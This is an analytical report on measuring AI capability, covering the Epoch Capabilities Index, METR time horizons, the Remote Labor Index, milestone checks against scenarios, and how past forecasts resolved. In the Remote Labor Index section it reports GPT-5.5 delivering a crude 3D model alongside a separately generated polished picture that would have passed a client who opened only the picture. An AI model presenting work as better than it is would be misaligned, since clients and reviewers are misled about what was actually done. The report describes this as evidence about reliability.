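| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

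The total more than doubled in about two years, but three of the ten abilities did not improve. In *From Checklists to Clusters*, Reynolds (2025) objects that a system can make up for having no long-term memory by being fast. He doubts that a system that cannot retain anything new between sessions is generally intelligent, whatever its total.

Other ways of combining the scores have their own problems. The median of GPT-5's ten scores is 5, close to the mean of 5.7. The minimum and the geometric mean (the tenth root of the scores' product) are both 0. Under either of these two rules, high speed could not make up for missing memory. But GPT-4 would also get 0, so neither rule would show any progress between the two models.

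Borrowing the list from psychology prevents anyone from quietly dropping an ability after seeing how badly AI does at it, as *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out. However, the list excludes the ability to act autonomously and, according to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), six physical or sensory abilities in the human theory. Agency and robotics, two of the five domains in the LEAP scenarios, therefore hardly affect the score, so AI in the imagined 2030 could score close to 100 while its robots still struggled with the dishwasher.

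### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI built the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) to compare old and new AI models, which have rarely been run on the same benchmarks. Early benchmarks became too easy to be worth running, and GPT-4 would have scored close to zero on many of the later ones. The index has no list of abilities and no weights chosen by hand.

The solution comes from school exams. Suppose Ben takes only an easy exam, Cara only a hard one, and Ana both. If Ana gets 90 per cent on the easy exam and 40 per cent on the hard one, her results show how much harder the second is, so an examiner can compare Ben with Cara. With enough overlapping results, a statistical model can place hundreds of pupils and dozens of exams on one scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, calls this stitching benchmarks together.

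Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula that connects a model to a benchmark:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, which is its ECI. D is the benchmark's difficulty on the same scale, and α is its slope. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50 per cent. The slope determines how quickly the score changes on either side of that point. Two benchmarks with a difficulty of 145.4 show the effect:

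| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

ARC-AGI separates models very well when their ability is close to its difficulty, but it soon becomes useless for stronger models because they all score almost 100 per cent. WeirdML is less precise but works over a wider range of ability.

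Epoch AI's software finds the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit the scores, without using a model's release date or the computing power behind it. A model needs at least four scores between 10 and 90 per cent to qualify, and in summer 2026 the index drew on 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. The units are arbitrary, and Epoch AI sets the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

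| Model | Release | ECI | 90 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8–130.1 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9–143.7 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | fixed |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 159.0–164.9 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 |

GPT-6 Astra reached 166 in September 2026. Epoch AI calculates that the highest score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem step by step before answering. Models not trained to do this improved by only 6 points a year. A 14-point gain corresponds to a rise from about 19 to 81 per cent on ARC-AGI and from about 36 to 64 per cent on WeirdML.

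The intervals for GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude Fable 5 overlap almost completely, so the index can't show which is better. Each interval is about six points wide, equivalent to five months of progress at the recent rate.

### What the index leaves out and what it assumes

The ECI ranks language models, so a robot that learned to load a dishwasher would not raise it. To be included, a benchmark must give a score between 0 and 1. This excludes contests such as WebDev Arena, which rates models through head-to-head comparisons. People often judge design this way because it has no single right answer. The general index also omits many cybersecurity benchmarks, which Epoch AI uses only in a separate cyber index.

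A more basic limitation is that each model gets only one value of C. If one model's value is higher than another's, the formula gives it a higher expected score on every benchmark. Real models don't always behave like this. Jaeho Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, calculated separate values for two domains:

| Model | Overall | Mathematics | Software engineering |
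|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 166 | 170 | 164 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 164 | not given | 167 |

A 170 in mathematics means that Astra does as well on mathematics benchmarks as a model with an overall ECI of 170 would. Someone choosing a programming assistant by the overall figure would pick Astra, which is the weaker of the two at programming. Astra also scores six points higher in mathematics than in software engineering, a gap equal to about five months of progress. Six points would be a large difference between two models released in the same month, but it is small compared with the 40 points between GPT-4 and Astra.

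### Whether one factor explains most of the differences

A single number is a reasonable summary of a model's capability only if models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on the others. Researchers check this with factor analysis, a method for identifying a few hidden abilities behind many test scores. In human intelligence research, one general factor typically accounts for 40 to 60 per cent of the variation between people.

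The first such study of language models, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell and colleagues, 2023), found three factors instead of one: comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. Together they explained 82 per cent of the variation. But the sample had only 29 models, and the factors were not independent. Comprehension had a correlation of 0.51 with reasoning and 0.43 with language modelling, according to the review of this research in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026). The review also describes a later analysis in which a general factor explained 65.6 per cent of the variation, alongside a smaller factor for reading, writing and specialist knowledge.

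*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), which has the largest of the recent samples, gives more support to a single factor. It covers 156 models and ten benchmarks, and one factor explains 75 per cent of the variation. Every benchmark's correlation with that factor, called its loading, was above 0.76. The square of the loading is the share of a benchmark's variation that the factor explains, so that share could be as low as 58 per cent for the worst-fitting benchmark. The rest would come from something else, such as a particular model's training in mathematics.

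*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports an even higher share, 90 per cent, for five benchmarks. But some of its comparisons rest on very few models, and a programming test had almost no correlation (0.04) with a hard test of general knowledge. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) also found that a general component captured much of the variation, but needed further components for reasoning and programming.

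A strong general factor could simply reflect the mix of older and newer AI models in a sample released over several years. The newer ones had more computing power, more data and better training methods, so they do better at nearly everything, even if skill in mathematics does nothing for skill in law. Similarly, among children aged between five and fifteen, those with bigger feet would read better, because older children have bigger feet and have spent longer at school. A researcher could test this explanation by comparing only models of similar size released within a few months of each other.

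The cause of these correlations matters for scenarios. If general ability produces them, progress in mathematics should bring progress in other domains. If they arise because companies are working on every domain at once, they could disappear when companies concentrate on one. These studies also use language benchmarks, so a general factor in them is little evidence that research and robotics will advance together.

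The 156-model study draws a more critical conclusion from its result. If ten popular benchmarks measure much the same thing, a high average across them shows less breadth than it appears to.

### How METR measures a time horizon

A planner can't tell what an AI model can do from a score of 166, but learns something about it from knowing that the model can complete half of the software tasks that take a person 12 hours. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced METR's time horizon for this reason.

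METR first measures how long the tasks take people. It hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average, and gives them the same instructions as the AI. The length of a task is normally the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person takes two hours and another eight, it counts as a four-hour task. Failed attempts don't affect the length, which may make some of the hardest tasks look shorter than they are. When METR has no reliable times for a task, it uses experts' estimates.

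The AI then attempts each task about six times, and METR fits a curve to the results. The curve can be written as follows:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here t is the length of the task, h is the 50 per cent time horizon, and β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 16 hours and β is 0.85, the model has an even chance of completing a 16-hour task. It has an 80 per cent chance when (t / h)^β equals 0.25, which gives a task length of about 3.1 hours. These figures are close to METR's results for Claude Mythos Preview, which were at least 16 hours at 50 per cent success and 3.1 hours at 80 per cent.

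If the model were equally likely to fail in every hour of work, the 80 per cent horizon would be about a third of the other figure, or five hours. The actual gap is wider because the fitted curve falls more gradually as tasks get longer. This means the model fails some fairly short tasks and completes some very long ones.

A model's chance of success can differ widely between tasks of the same length, even at its 50 per cent horizon. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks of between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

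Employers would usually prefer a horizon at 99 per cent success, but it is much harder to measure. METR would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and even a few faulty ones would spoil the result, because no AI can legitimately score above 99 per cent on a benchmark where one task in a hundred is broken.

### When the tasks run out

To estimate a horizon, METR needs some tasks the AI can do and others it can't. Claude Opus 4.6 completed some of the hardest tasks in the set, which left little evidence about the limits of its abilities. METR's best estimate was 12 hours, but Timothy Lee (2026) pointed out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. The previous leader, GPT-5.2, had a horizon about half as long. The apparent doubling in two months could therefore have been real progress or mostly noise.

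METR has since warned that any measurement above 16 hours is unreliable with this task set. It can't easily add longer tasks, because each has to be timed, and paying several experienced programmers to spend a month on the same project is expensive. One alternative is to predict horizons from a composite index. When the ECI began, Epoch AI found that the horizon doubled with roughly every 5-point increase. If the index rises 14 points a year, the horizon would double about every 4.3 months, which is close to METR's own recent measurements. Benjamin Todd, who founded the careers organization 80,000 Hours, used Anthropic's version of the index to estimate that the best available models could do tasks of 30 to 40 hours. His estimate assumes that the relationship holds at task lengths where nobody has tested it.

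Even within the measured range, one doubling of the time horizon may not represent as much improvement as another. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI models, and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The horizon rose from about 4 minutes for GPT-4 in 2023 to about 40 minutes for o1 at the end of 2024. Much of that tenfold gain may have required less improvement than it seemed, while later gains may be more impressive than they look on the standard chart.

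### Different work, different horizons

METR's tasks are mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR found similar exponential growth in other domains, but from very different starting points, and it expects time horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. An AI that can do 16-hour software tasks could have a horizon of a few minutes for some other kind of work.

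The tasks also come with clear instructions and automatic scoring. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* argues that they are too artificial to show whether AI will replace office workers. For instance, they require no negotiation with other people and rarely penalise mistakes. Witkin also objects that the human completion times come from a small and biased sample. METR acknowledges much of the first criticism and has found that AI does substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when automatic tests score it.

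In November 2026, METR's update *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) extended its measurements to longer tasks, some of which require judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful and that AI was worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Choosing a promising research project is probably more like these tasks than like fixing a program that either runs or doesn't.

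OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed 46 per cent of the company's research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35 per cent of those that would take four to eight. If METR's curve applied to these tasks with the same slope as in the example above, the 50 per cent horizon would be roughly two and a half to three hours. Success also varied by type of work, from 79 per cent for monitoring training runs to 25 per cent for writing the code that serves models to users.

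Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimates 80 per cent horizons on real tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting the OpenAI figure upwards for unclear tasks and faulty tools. The horizons predicted from the ECI are 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. Part of the gap arises because METR times people who are new to a project, and Naam accepts that someone who knows the work might be up to ten times faster. Even a tenfold correction would leave the predicted horizons three to four times as long as those on real work.

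### The case for one number

A single scale lets researchers test whether AI progress is speeding up. One benchmark isn't enough, because scores rise quickly in the middle of the range and slowly near 100 per cent regardless of whether progress is accelerating. Epoch AI found that its index rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 afterwards. Growth in METR's time horizon also accelerated, by about 40 per cent, in October 2024. The two measures share many models and some skills, so they aren't independent, but disagreement between them would have been worrying.

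The index has also become evidence in the debate about AI improving itself. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR's investigation of Anthropic relied partly on the company's own version of the ECI, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent interval 1.5 to 2.8). The index alone can't be used to determine what caused the acceleration, and Naam argues that much of it came from Anthropic catching up with its competitors.

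Forecasts of a number are also easy to score, because nobody has to decide what counts as, say, a respectable short story. Suppose that in August 2025, when the highest ECI was 150, one forecaster predicted 162 for September 2026 and another predicted 175. Astra scored 166, so their errors were 4 and 9 points, or 16 and 81 when squared. The question would still have to specify which version of the index to use, because Epoch AI refits the whole statistical model when new results arrive, which can slightly change the scores of older AI models.

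### The case against it

Whether AI progress is speeding up depends on the size of the gains at different times, and it is not clear that the ECI measures those sizes consistently. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) draws a comparison with temperature. One degree Celsius is the same amount of heating anywhere on the thermometer, but no measure of AI has a unit that always represents the same improvement in capability. Epoch AI's ECI scale is linear in theory, so a 10-point gain should be equally impressive from 100 or from 140, but this depends on the formula the researchers chose.

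The same progress can look steady on the ECI but accelerating when measured by time horizon. If an AI model with an ECI of 150 has a time horizon of two hours, models at 155 and 160 should have horizons of about four and eight hours. The index rises by 5 points each time, while the horizon rises by two hours and then by four. A claim that progress has doubled in speed is therefore safest when it specifies the measure, and it is better supported if several different measures agree.

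A single number is also difficult to turn back into milestones. At 14 points a year, the highest ECI would reach about 226 by the end of 2030. If growth slowed to 6 points a year from September 2026, it would reach about 192. A forecaster could be scored precisely on these fast and slow scenarios, but the two would look almost the same on existing benchmarks. The formula gives expected WeirdML scores of 99.8 and 98 per cent respectively, and practically 100 per cent on ARC-AGI for both. Neither ECI value shows whether AI can run a laboratory or fix a leaking pipe.

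Each domain's rating would have to come from elsewhere, as in the OECD's capability profile, or from testing models on the work itself. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six AI models on real tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of the models, including the two with the highest ECI scores, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. Someone deciding whether to hire a research assistant would learn more from those results than from the difference between ECI scores of 164 and 166.

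## Which milestones AI systems had reached by late 2026

By November 2026, testers had tried AI systems on enough real work, from freelance commissions to simulated company deals, to check many of the scenario milestones directly. The scenarios describe the end of 2030, so AI systems have four more years to reach the milestones they have missed. The table covers the milestones closest to what AI systems could do. "No verdict" means the best evidence does not cover the task closely enough to judge.

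| Scenario | Milestone | Verdict | Main evidence | Cost and reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | Half of freelance software jobs of about 8 hours | Partly met | Independent tests | Quality compared with a professional's; spending capped |
| Moderate | Almost all freelance software jobs of up to 5 days | Not met | Independent tests | As above |
| Slow | Literature reviews as good as a capable PhD student's | Partly met | Anthropic's own tests | Not compared with a professional's |
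| Moderate | Runs a laboratory with human assistants | Not met | Anthropic's own tests | Not measured |
| Slow | Respectable short stories; a song as good as a label release | No verdict | One-off demonstrations | Not measured |
| Slow | Household errands of up to an hour | Partly met | OpenAI's own tests | Success and time measured, cost not |
| Moderate | Business projects lasting several days | Not met | Independent tests | Success measured; cost only in a company's comparison |
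| Moderate | Taxis that drive anywhere a human can | Not met | Public taxi services | Early safety records only |
| Slow | Simple kitchen chores in some homes | No verdict | Anthropic's demonstrations | Not measured |
| Slow | Repetitive precision work in factories | Met | Long commercial use | Good enough for buyers |

The rapid scenario requires AI to match or beat the best people at most of this work, and none of these tests shows that it does.

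### Freelance and long software jobs

The Remote Labor Index is the best independent test of how well AI systems do freelance work. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* (2025). They collected 240 finished projects from 358 freelancers on Upwork, a website where clients hire people for single jobs. An AI system gets the client's brief and files, and human reviewers compare its work with the freelancer's. The main result, the automation rate, is the share of projects in which a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least equal to the freelancer's.

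The best system completed 2.5 per cent of the projects in October 2025. By July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8 per cent, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Claude Fable 5.2 led the 10 November ranking with 41.3 per cent, or 99 of the 240 projects, as the Dutch news site Welingelichte Kringen reported in *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026). The next best systems, Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, each completed about 21 per cent.

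The Center for AI Safety calculates that the rate doubles every three months, but this will have to stop soon because the rate would reach 100 per cent in another four months. Some of the rise came from better test conditions. Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* gives the original spending limit as $30 per project. By July the limit was $50, or $150 for Fable 5, and each system had up to 24 hours, a computer with more than 30 professional programs, and a second AI agent to criticize its drafts. An older model might have done better with the same help.

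The score of 41 per cent is only indirect evidence about the slow scenario's software milestone, because software is one of the index's 23 categories, which also include architecture, animation and data analysis. The score does look close to the milestone, especially as half of the projects took the freelancer more than 11.5 hours. Two accounts of AI's performance on the software projects disagree. In July the Center for AI Safety gave coding as an example of work that takes people hours and AI minutes, while Welingelichte Kringen wrote in November that programming jobs often still go wrong. Separate results for each category would settle this.

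Software tests outside the index also conflict. METR's time horizon of at least 16 hours would put AI well past the slow milestone, but it comes from tidy tasks with automatic scoring. On OpenAI's own research tasks of four to eight hours, agents succeeded 35 per cent of the time. The slow milestone can fairly be called "partly met". None of these results is close to the "almost all" required by the moderate milestone.

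The index also casts doubt on whether hours are a good measure of difficulty for AI. When the Center for AI Safety grouped the projects by how long they took a person, AI did no worse on the longer ones, and perhaps slightly better. For example, a professional can transcribe a piece of music quickly, but AI still can't do it well. If freelance work in general is like this, an AI system that handles half of the eight-hour jobs might also handle about half of the five-day jobs, and moving from the slow scenario to the moderate one would depend almost entirely on raising the success rate.

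Whether AI meets the cost condition depends on who pays for failed projects. If Fable 5 had spent its full $150 budget on every project, its 15.8 per cent success rate would have put the cost of each accepted project at about $950, while the average project was worth $633 to the freelancer. At a 41.3 per cent success rate, the same budget would put the cost at about $360. These are upper limits, because many projects use less than the full budget. But a client with a $100 job could still pay more for the AI than for a person.

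Reliability is a bigger problem, because the client may not notice a bad result. When asked to redesign a bathroom, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 delivered a crude 3D model and a beautiful picture of the finished room, made separately with an image generator. Anyone who opened only the picture would have accepted the job. When the Center for AI Safety tried using an AI judge, it passed 17.9 per cent of GPT-5.5's projects, compared with 6.25 per cent for human reviewers.

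Scale AI reports that its human reviewers agree 94.4 per cent of the time. If that figure dates from the launch, it is weak evidence that they judge reliably, because two reviewers who each accepted 2.5 per cent of projects at random would agree about 95 per cent of the time by rejecting nearly everything. High agreement is stronger evidence now that the best system passes two projects in five. On its *Remote Labor Index* page, Epoch AI rates the index "not enough info", rather than verified or flawed.

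### Research and mathematics

The most detailed evidence on research comes from Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos 5.2, the same model as Fable 5.2 with fewer safeguards. Participants had 16 hours to complete a demanding scientific project on either bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) or rare earths. In the results, which Mowshowitz quotes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, 27 of the 32 participants said they could not have finished in time without the model, and graders estimated that reproducing the reports without it would take 15 working days.

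Taken at face value, that is a speed-up of about seven and a half times. But no report scored higher than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, so the model mostly helped people produce impractical plans faster. Anthropic found it very good at supporting literature reviews and analysis, but poor at judging which ideas were new. It also sometimes cited papers that had little to do with the problem. Literature reviews are largely meant to establish what is new, and a capable PhD student should be able to do that. The slow scenario's literature-review milestone is therefore only partly met, and the evidence comes from Anthropic, which sells the model.

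Slow progress also means that AI rarely finds new, workable solutions to hard problems. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic claims that the model solved two open problems in the physics of black holes. Such solutions would have to become frequent to contradict the slow-progress scenario. Anthropic also claims that the model formalized the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours, rewriting it so that a computer can check every step. Mathematicians have had a proof since the 1990s, so this is not a new discovery, but outsiders can verify the result much more easily than most claims about research.

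In the moderate scenario, AI runs a laboratory with human assistants. Anthropic says its model designed three working electronic devices from scratch, which requires some of the same skills. But running a laboratory involves more than a single design project. It means choosing experiments, interpreting failures and deciding what to try next, and the low feasibility scores suggest that AI is not ready for this. The tests also did not compare the model's cost or error rate with those of professional researchers.

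### Writing and music

The song milestone in the slow scenario requires listeners to rate an AI song as highly as a major-label release without knowing which is which. The Remote Labor Index includes audio work, and Scale AI found that AI's early successes included making sound effects and separating a singer's voice from the music, neither of which involves composing a song. The index's reviewers also know which version is the freelancer's, because they use it as the standard, so any preference for human work could affect their judgement.

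Ethan Mollick gives a more ambitious example in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, on his blog One Useful Thing. He asked Fable 5.2 for the most impressive thing he could show his readers, and it made a short film entirely in code, with a twist at the end. Mollick thought it was on the level of a human expert who could also use only code, but he was the only judge and knew that Fable 5.2 had made it.

A clever film made from one prompt suggests that "respectable" short stories are within reach, but it is weak evidence about novels, which must keep plot and characters consistent for hundreds of pages. In the Remote Labor Index, AI has trouble with consistency on a much smaller scale. Early systems drew houses whose design changed between views, and Welingelichte Kringen lists projects with many interlocking files as still among the hardest in November. The rapid scenario's prize-winning novel and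 album have no standard test, because someone would have to persuade a prize jury to take part.

### Assistants and business projects

An assistant in the slow scenario handles well-defined household errands of up to an hour and books a week's family holiday. OpenAI claims in *GPT-6 Astra* that its model can fill in online forms, organize a calendar and do research on the web. The model scored 72.6 per cent on OSWorld 2.0, a set of computer tasks, and took about 40 minutes per task. The previous model scored 65.7 per cent and took about 75 minutes.

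Even the newer result still implies a lot of errors, which is a particular problem when a mistake means flights on the wrong day. OpenAI also has a test of everyday tasks, LifeVal, which sounds closer to household errands. But IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) only gives LifeVal results comparing two OpenAI models, so they don't show how either compares with a competent assistant.

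In the moderate scenario, an AI assistant manages business projects that last several days. Mollick told Fable 5.2 to start a business that would earn him $20,000 a year and take 20 minutes of his time a month. The model considered 22 ideas and chose a newsletter for equipment salespeople about upcoming park and water projects, then read public records from 201 local governments to write the first issues. This is much more than running an errand, but nobody yet knows whether anyone will pay for the newsletter.

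Independent tests of office work show how often AI fails at longer projects:

| Test | What AI has to do | Best published result |
|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase | Projects that would take people weeks, using thousands of messages, emails and data files | All requirements met on 3 per cent of tasks |
| GDPx | Assignments in eleven fields, with a default limit of eight hours | 12 per cent overall; nearly every model scored 0 in finance and law |
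| Agents' Last Exam, hardest tier | Long professional tasks that need deep expertise | 0 per cent |
| Epoch AI's own work | Tasks such as designing graphics and planning research | 65 per cent of the requirements in October |

The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* reports the first result, Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check* the second, The College Fix's *Far from human level* the third, and Hong, Burnham and Bye's *We tried to automate Epoch* (2026) the fourth. All four predate Fable 5.2. The AA-Briefcase and Agents' Last Exam results are for Fable 5, which scored less than half as high as Fable 5.2 on the Remote Labor Index. Newer models would probably score higher.

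The figures of 3 and 65 per cent conflict less than they appear to. An AI system that meets each of 20 independent requirements 85 per cent of the time will meet all 20 on about 4 per cent of tasks. Partial credit shows how much of the work AI can do, while the share of tasks with no failures shows how often someone could use the result without checking it. The scenarios' reliability condition is closer to the second measure. In Hong's November test, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra also fell short of Epoch AI's standard for employees.

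Costs are falling quickly according to OpenAI, which claims that GPT-6.2 Astra beat Fable 5.2 by 5.5 percentage points on Agents' Last Exam at about 5 per cent of the cost per task. The comparison uses partial credit, and Fable's result covers only 113 of the 122 tasks. AI may therefore meet the cost condition on long projects well before it meets the reliability condition.

### Cars and robots

Driverless cars are the most successful robots so far. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* describes them as deployed at mass scale, with promising early safety records. But the taxi companies choose where their cars operate, and the moderate scenario requires a car that can drive anywhere a human can. The slow scenario, in which driverless cars have improved but none has reached Level 5, is still accurate.

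The slow scenario's factory milestone was the easiest to reach. Bouchard quotes its example of moving silicon wafers around a chip factory, which robots were doing long before the scenario existed. Chipmakers would not keep buying these robots if they were too expensive or dropped the wafers. The moderate scenario also requires factory robots to switch between tasks, which is a separate ability.

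Household robots are harder to assess. Stanford HAI reports that robots still struggle in unstructured environments, and an unfamiliar kitchen is one. The task is easier in the slow scenario, where robots work in a consistent layout with occasional human help. In Anthropic's own demonstrations, robots controlled by Fable 5.2 unscrewed a bottle cap and solved a puzzle cube. Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* also quotes the company's claim that Fable 5.2 beat most specialized systems on RoboDojo, a test with a simulated two-armed robot.

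These results are impressive for a general model, but simulated objects don't break, and a video of one success doesn't show how many attempts it took. To test the milestone, someone would have to put robots in a few dozen suitable kitchens, have them make coffee and load the dishwasher many times, and count the failures and requests for help.

Robots' lag behind software is a problem for anyone who expects rapid progress on every front. The blogger behind Bayesian Investor, who took part in LEAP in February 2026, gave the rapid scenario 49 per cent and the slow one only 3 per cent. For the rapid scenario to come true in full, household robots would have to progress from handling bottle caps to repairing plumbing in any home in the world within four years. Under the best-match rule, however, enough progress in software and research could outweigh clumsy robots.

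### How earlier forecasts turned out

AI performed at gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute had run the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts spent four months forecasting and debating long-term risks. Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 per cent chance of reaching gold-medal level by 2025, and AI experts gave it an 8.6 per cent chance.

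The experts did only slightly better. Under squared-error scoring, where 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible, the superforecasters score 0.95 and the experts 0.84. Someone who knew nothing and answered 50 per cent would score 0.25. One such failure could be bad luck, since events with a 2.3 per cent chance sometimes happen, but the Forecasting Research Institute found that both groups had also underestimated AI's scores on three other benchmarks, covering mathematics, general knowledge and reading. These are not three independent failures, because scores on the benchmarks tend to rise together.

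Hadshar (2023), in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, warned that superforecasters built their reputations mainly on short-range political and economic questions, and that there was little evidence of similar skill in technical fields. The median superforecaster in the tournament expected an advanced AI system, able to pass a two-hour Turing test and three other tests, in 2060, while the median expert expected it in 2046. Over the four months of debate, superforecasters' dates moved closer together and AI experts' dates moved further apart. The Olympiad result is a reason not to treat superforecasters' agreement as a sign that they are right.

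Some newer forecasts have also proved too low. In late 2025, the median LEAP expert expected the best score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of difficult programming problems, to be 14 per cent in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33 per cent shortly after the survey closed.

But as a commenter on the Institute's post pointed out, the section had only 15 problems, and GPT-5.2 solved five. Earlier models had solved one each, covering three different problems (20 per cent) in total. Five out of 15 is consistent with a true success rate of roughly 15 to 58 per cent. The experts were too cautious, but 15 problems are too few to tell by how much.

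LEAP's forecast for METR's time horizon came closer. The experts' median for the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours, but METR had already reported 3 hours 6 minutes in May. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the longest horizon at 80 per cent success was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April, so the experts' forecast implied a doubling about every seven months. The median superforecaster expected 3.5 hours, and the median member of the public expected 3, which the May result had already passed. If the horizon doubles every four months, as recent measurements suggest, it would pass 3.4 hours about two weeks after that result. The experts' median will be right only if METR reports hardly any further improvement by the end of December.

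### Forecasts for 2025, including some that were too high

The AI Digest, a website that explains AI trends, asked 421 people to predict the values of several measures at the end of 2025. Epoch AI reviewed the results with the AI Digest and the AI Futures Project. The forecasters were unusually confident about AI, and half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030.

| Measure | When the survey ran | Median forecast | End of 2025 |
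|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, AI research tasks (human experts score 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software problems | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, difficult mathematics | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
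| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's most important problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

These enthusiasts were nearly right about mathematics and AI research, but they underestimated progress in cybersecurity and overestimated scores on SWE-bench Verified. Many had expected these scores to rise especially fast because AI companies trained their models for that benchmark. *AI 2027* also overestimated progress on it. Forecasters who expected human-level AI before 2030 predicted the year's progress about as accurately as those who expected it later.

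On cybersecurity, some forecasters had expected companies to avoid publishing high scores that might attract scrutiny. Others thought the tasks were hard and did not extrapolate from the existing trend. The survey also covered the danger levels that OpenAI assigns to its own models. Forecasters gave only a 30 per cent chance that the level for biological, chemical and nuclear threats would rise from medium to high, which it did. Many had focused on whether AI could invent new threats and underestimated how much it could help people who had basic training.

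Forecasters underestimated AI revenue more than any other measure. This was partly because the $4.7 billion starting figure was several months old, and the true figure at the end of 2024 was closer to $6.4 billion. But many forecasters expected revenue to double or triple in a year, and even tripling from the correct figure would have given only $19.2 billion. The same forecasters overestimated how much the public would worry about AI and how prominent it would become in people's lives.

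### What resolved forecasts can show

A long-range forecast of AI progress can be proved too low before its deadline, but not too high. A 33 per cent score soon after the survey showed that LEAP's LiveCodeBench forecast for 2030 was too low, but an overestimate could not have been confirmed until the end of 2030. Any count of the long-range forecasts settled by late 2026 will therefore contain too many underestimates, even if experts are equally likely to err in either direction. The AI Digest survey is fairer because all its questions had the same deadline, and its errors went both ways.

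Benchmarks also produce results much sooner than trials of robots or drugs. A company can run a programming test on the day it finishes a model, whereas a trial of household robots needs machines, homes and months of visits. The resolved forecasts above are good evidence that many experts underestimated AI on digital tests. None of them is about driving, cooking or factory work, so they can't show whether the same experts are too cautious about physical tasks.

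Benchmark scores can also rise without an improvement in the ability that interests forecasters. Hong and colleagues explain that test designers often choose tasks that are easy to grade, and that companies sometimes train their models for a particular test. Designers also tend to base the difficulty on what earlier AI systems could do, not on what a job requires. RE-Bench, for example, has seven well-defined problems with quick feedback, while real AI researchers work with millions of lines of code and several projects at once. AI beat the human standard on RE-Bench, as the forecasters predicted, but that doesn't mean it can do a researcher's job.

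Tests based on paid work partly reduce this problem. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (2026), Brand and Burnham reviewed the Remote Labor Index and two similar tests. They expect higher scores to mean more useful AI, but warn that even a very high score wouldn't show that AI could replace a whole profession, because the tasks are too self-contained. Freelancers also have to find clients, work out what they really want and respond when they change their minds. The Remote Labor Index excludes every project that needs direct contact with a client, including tutoring and the customer service work that appears in all three scenarios.

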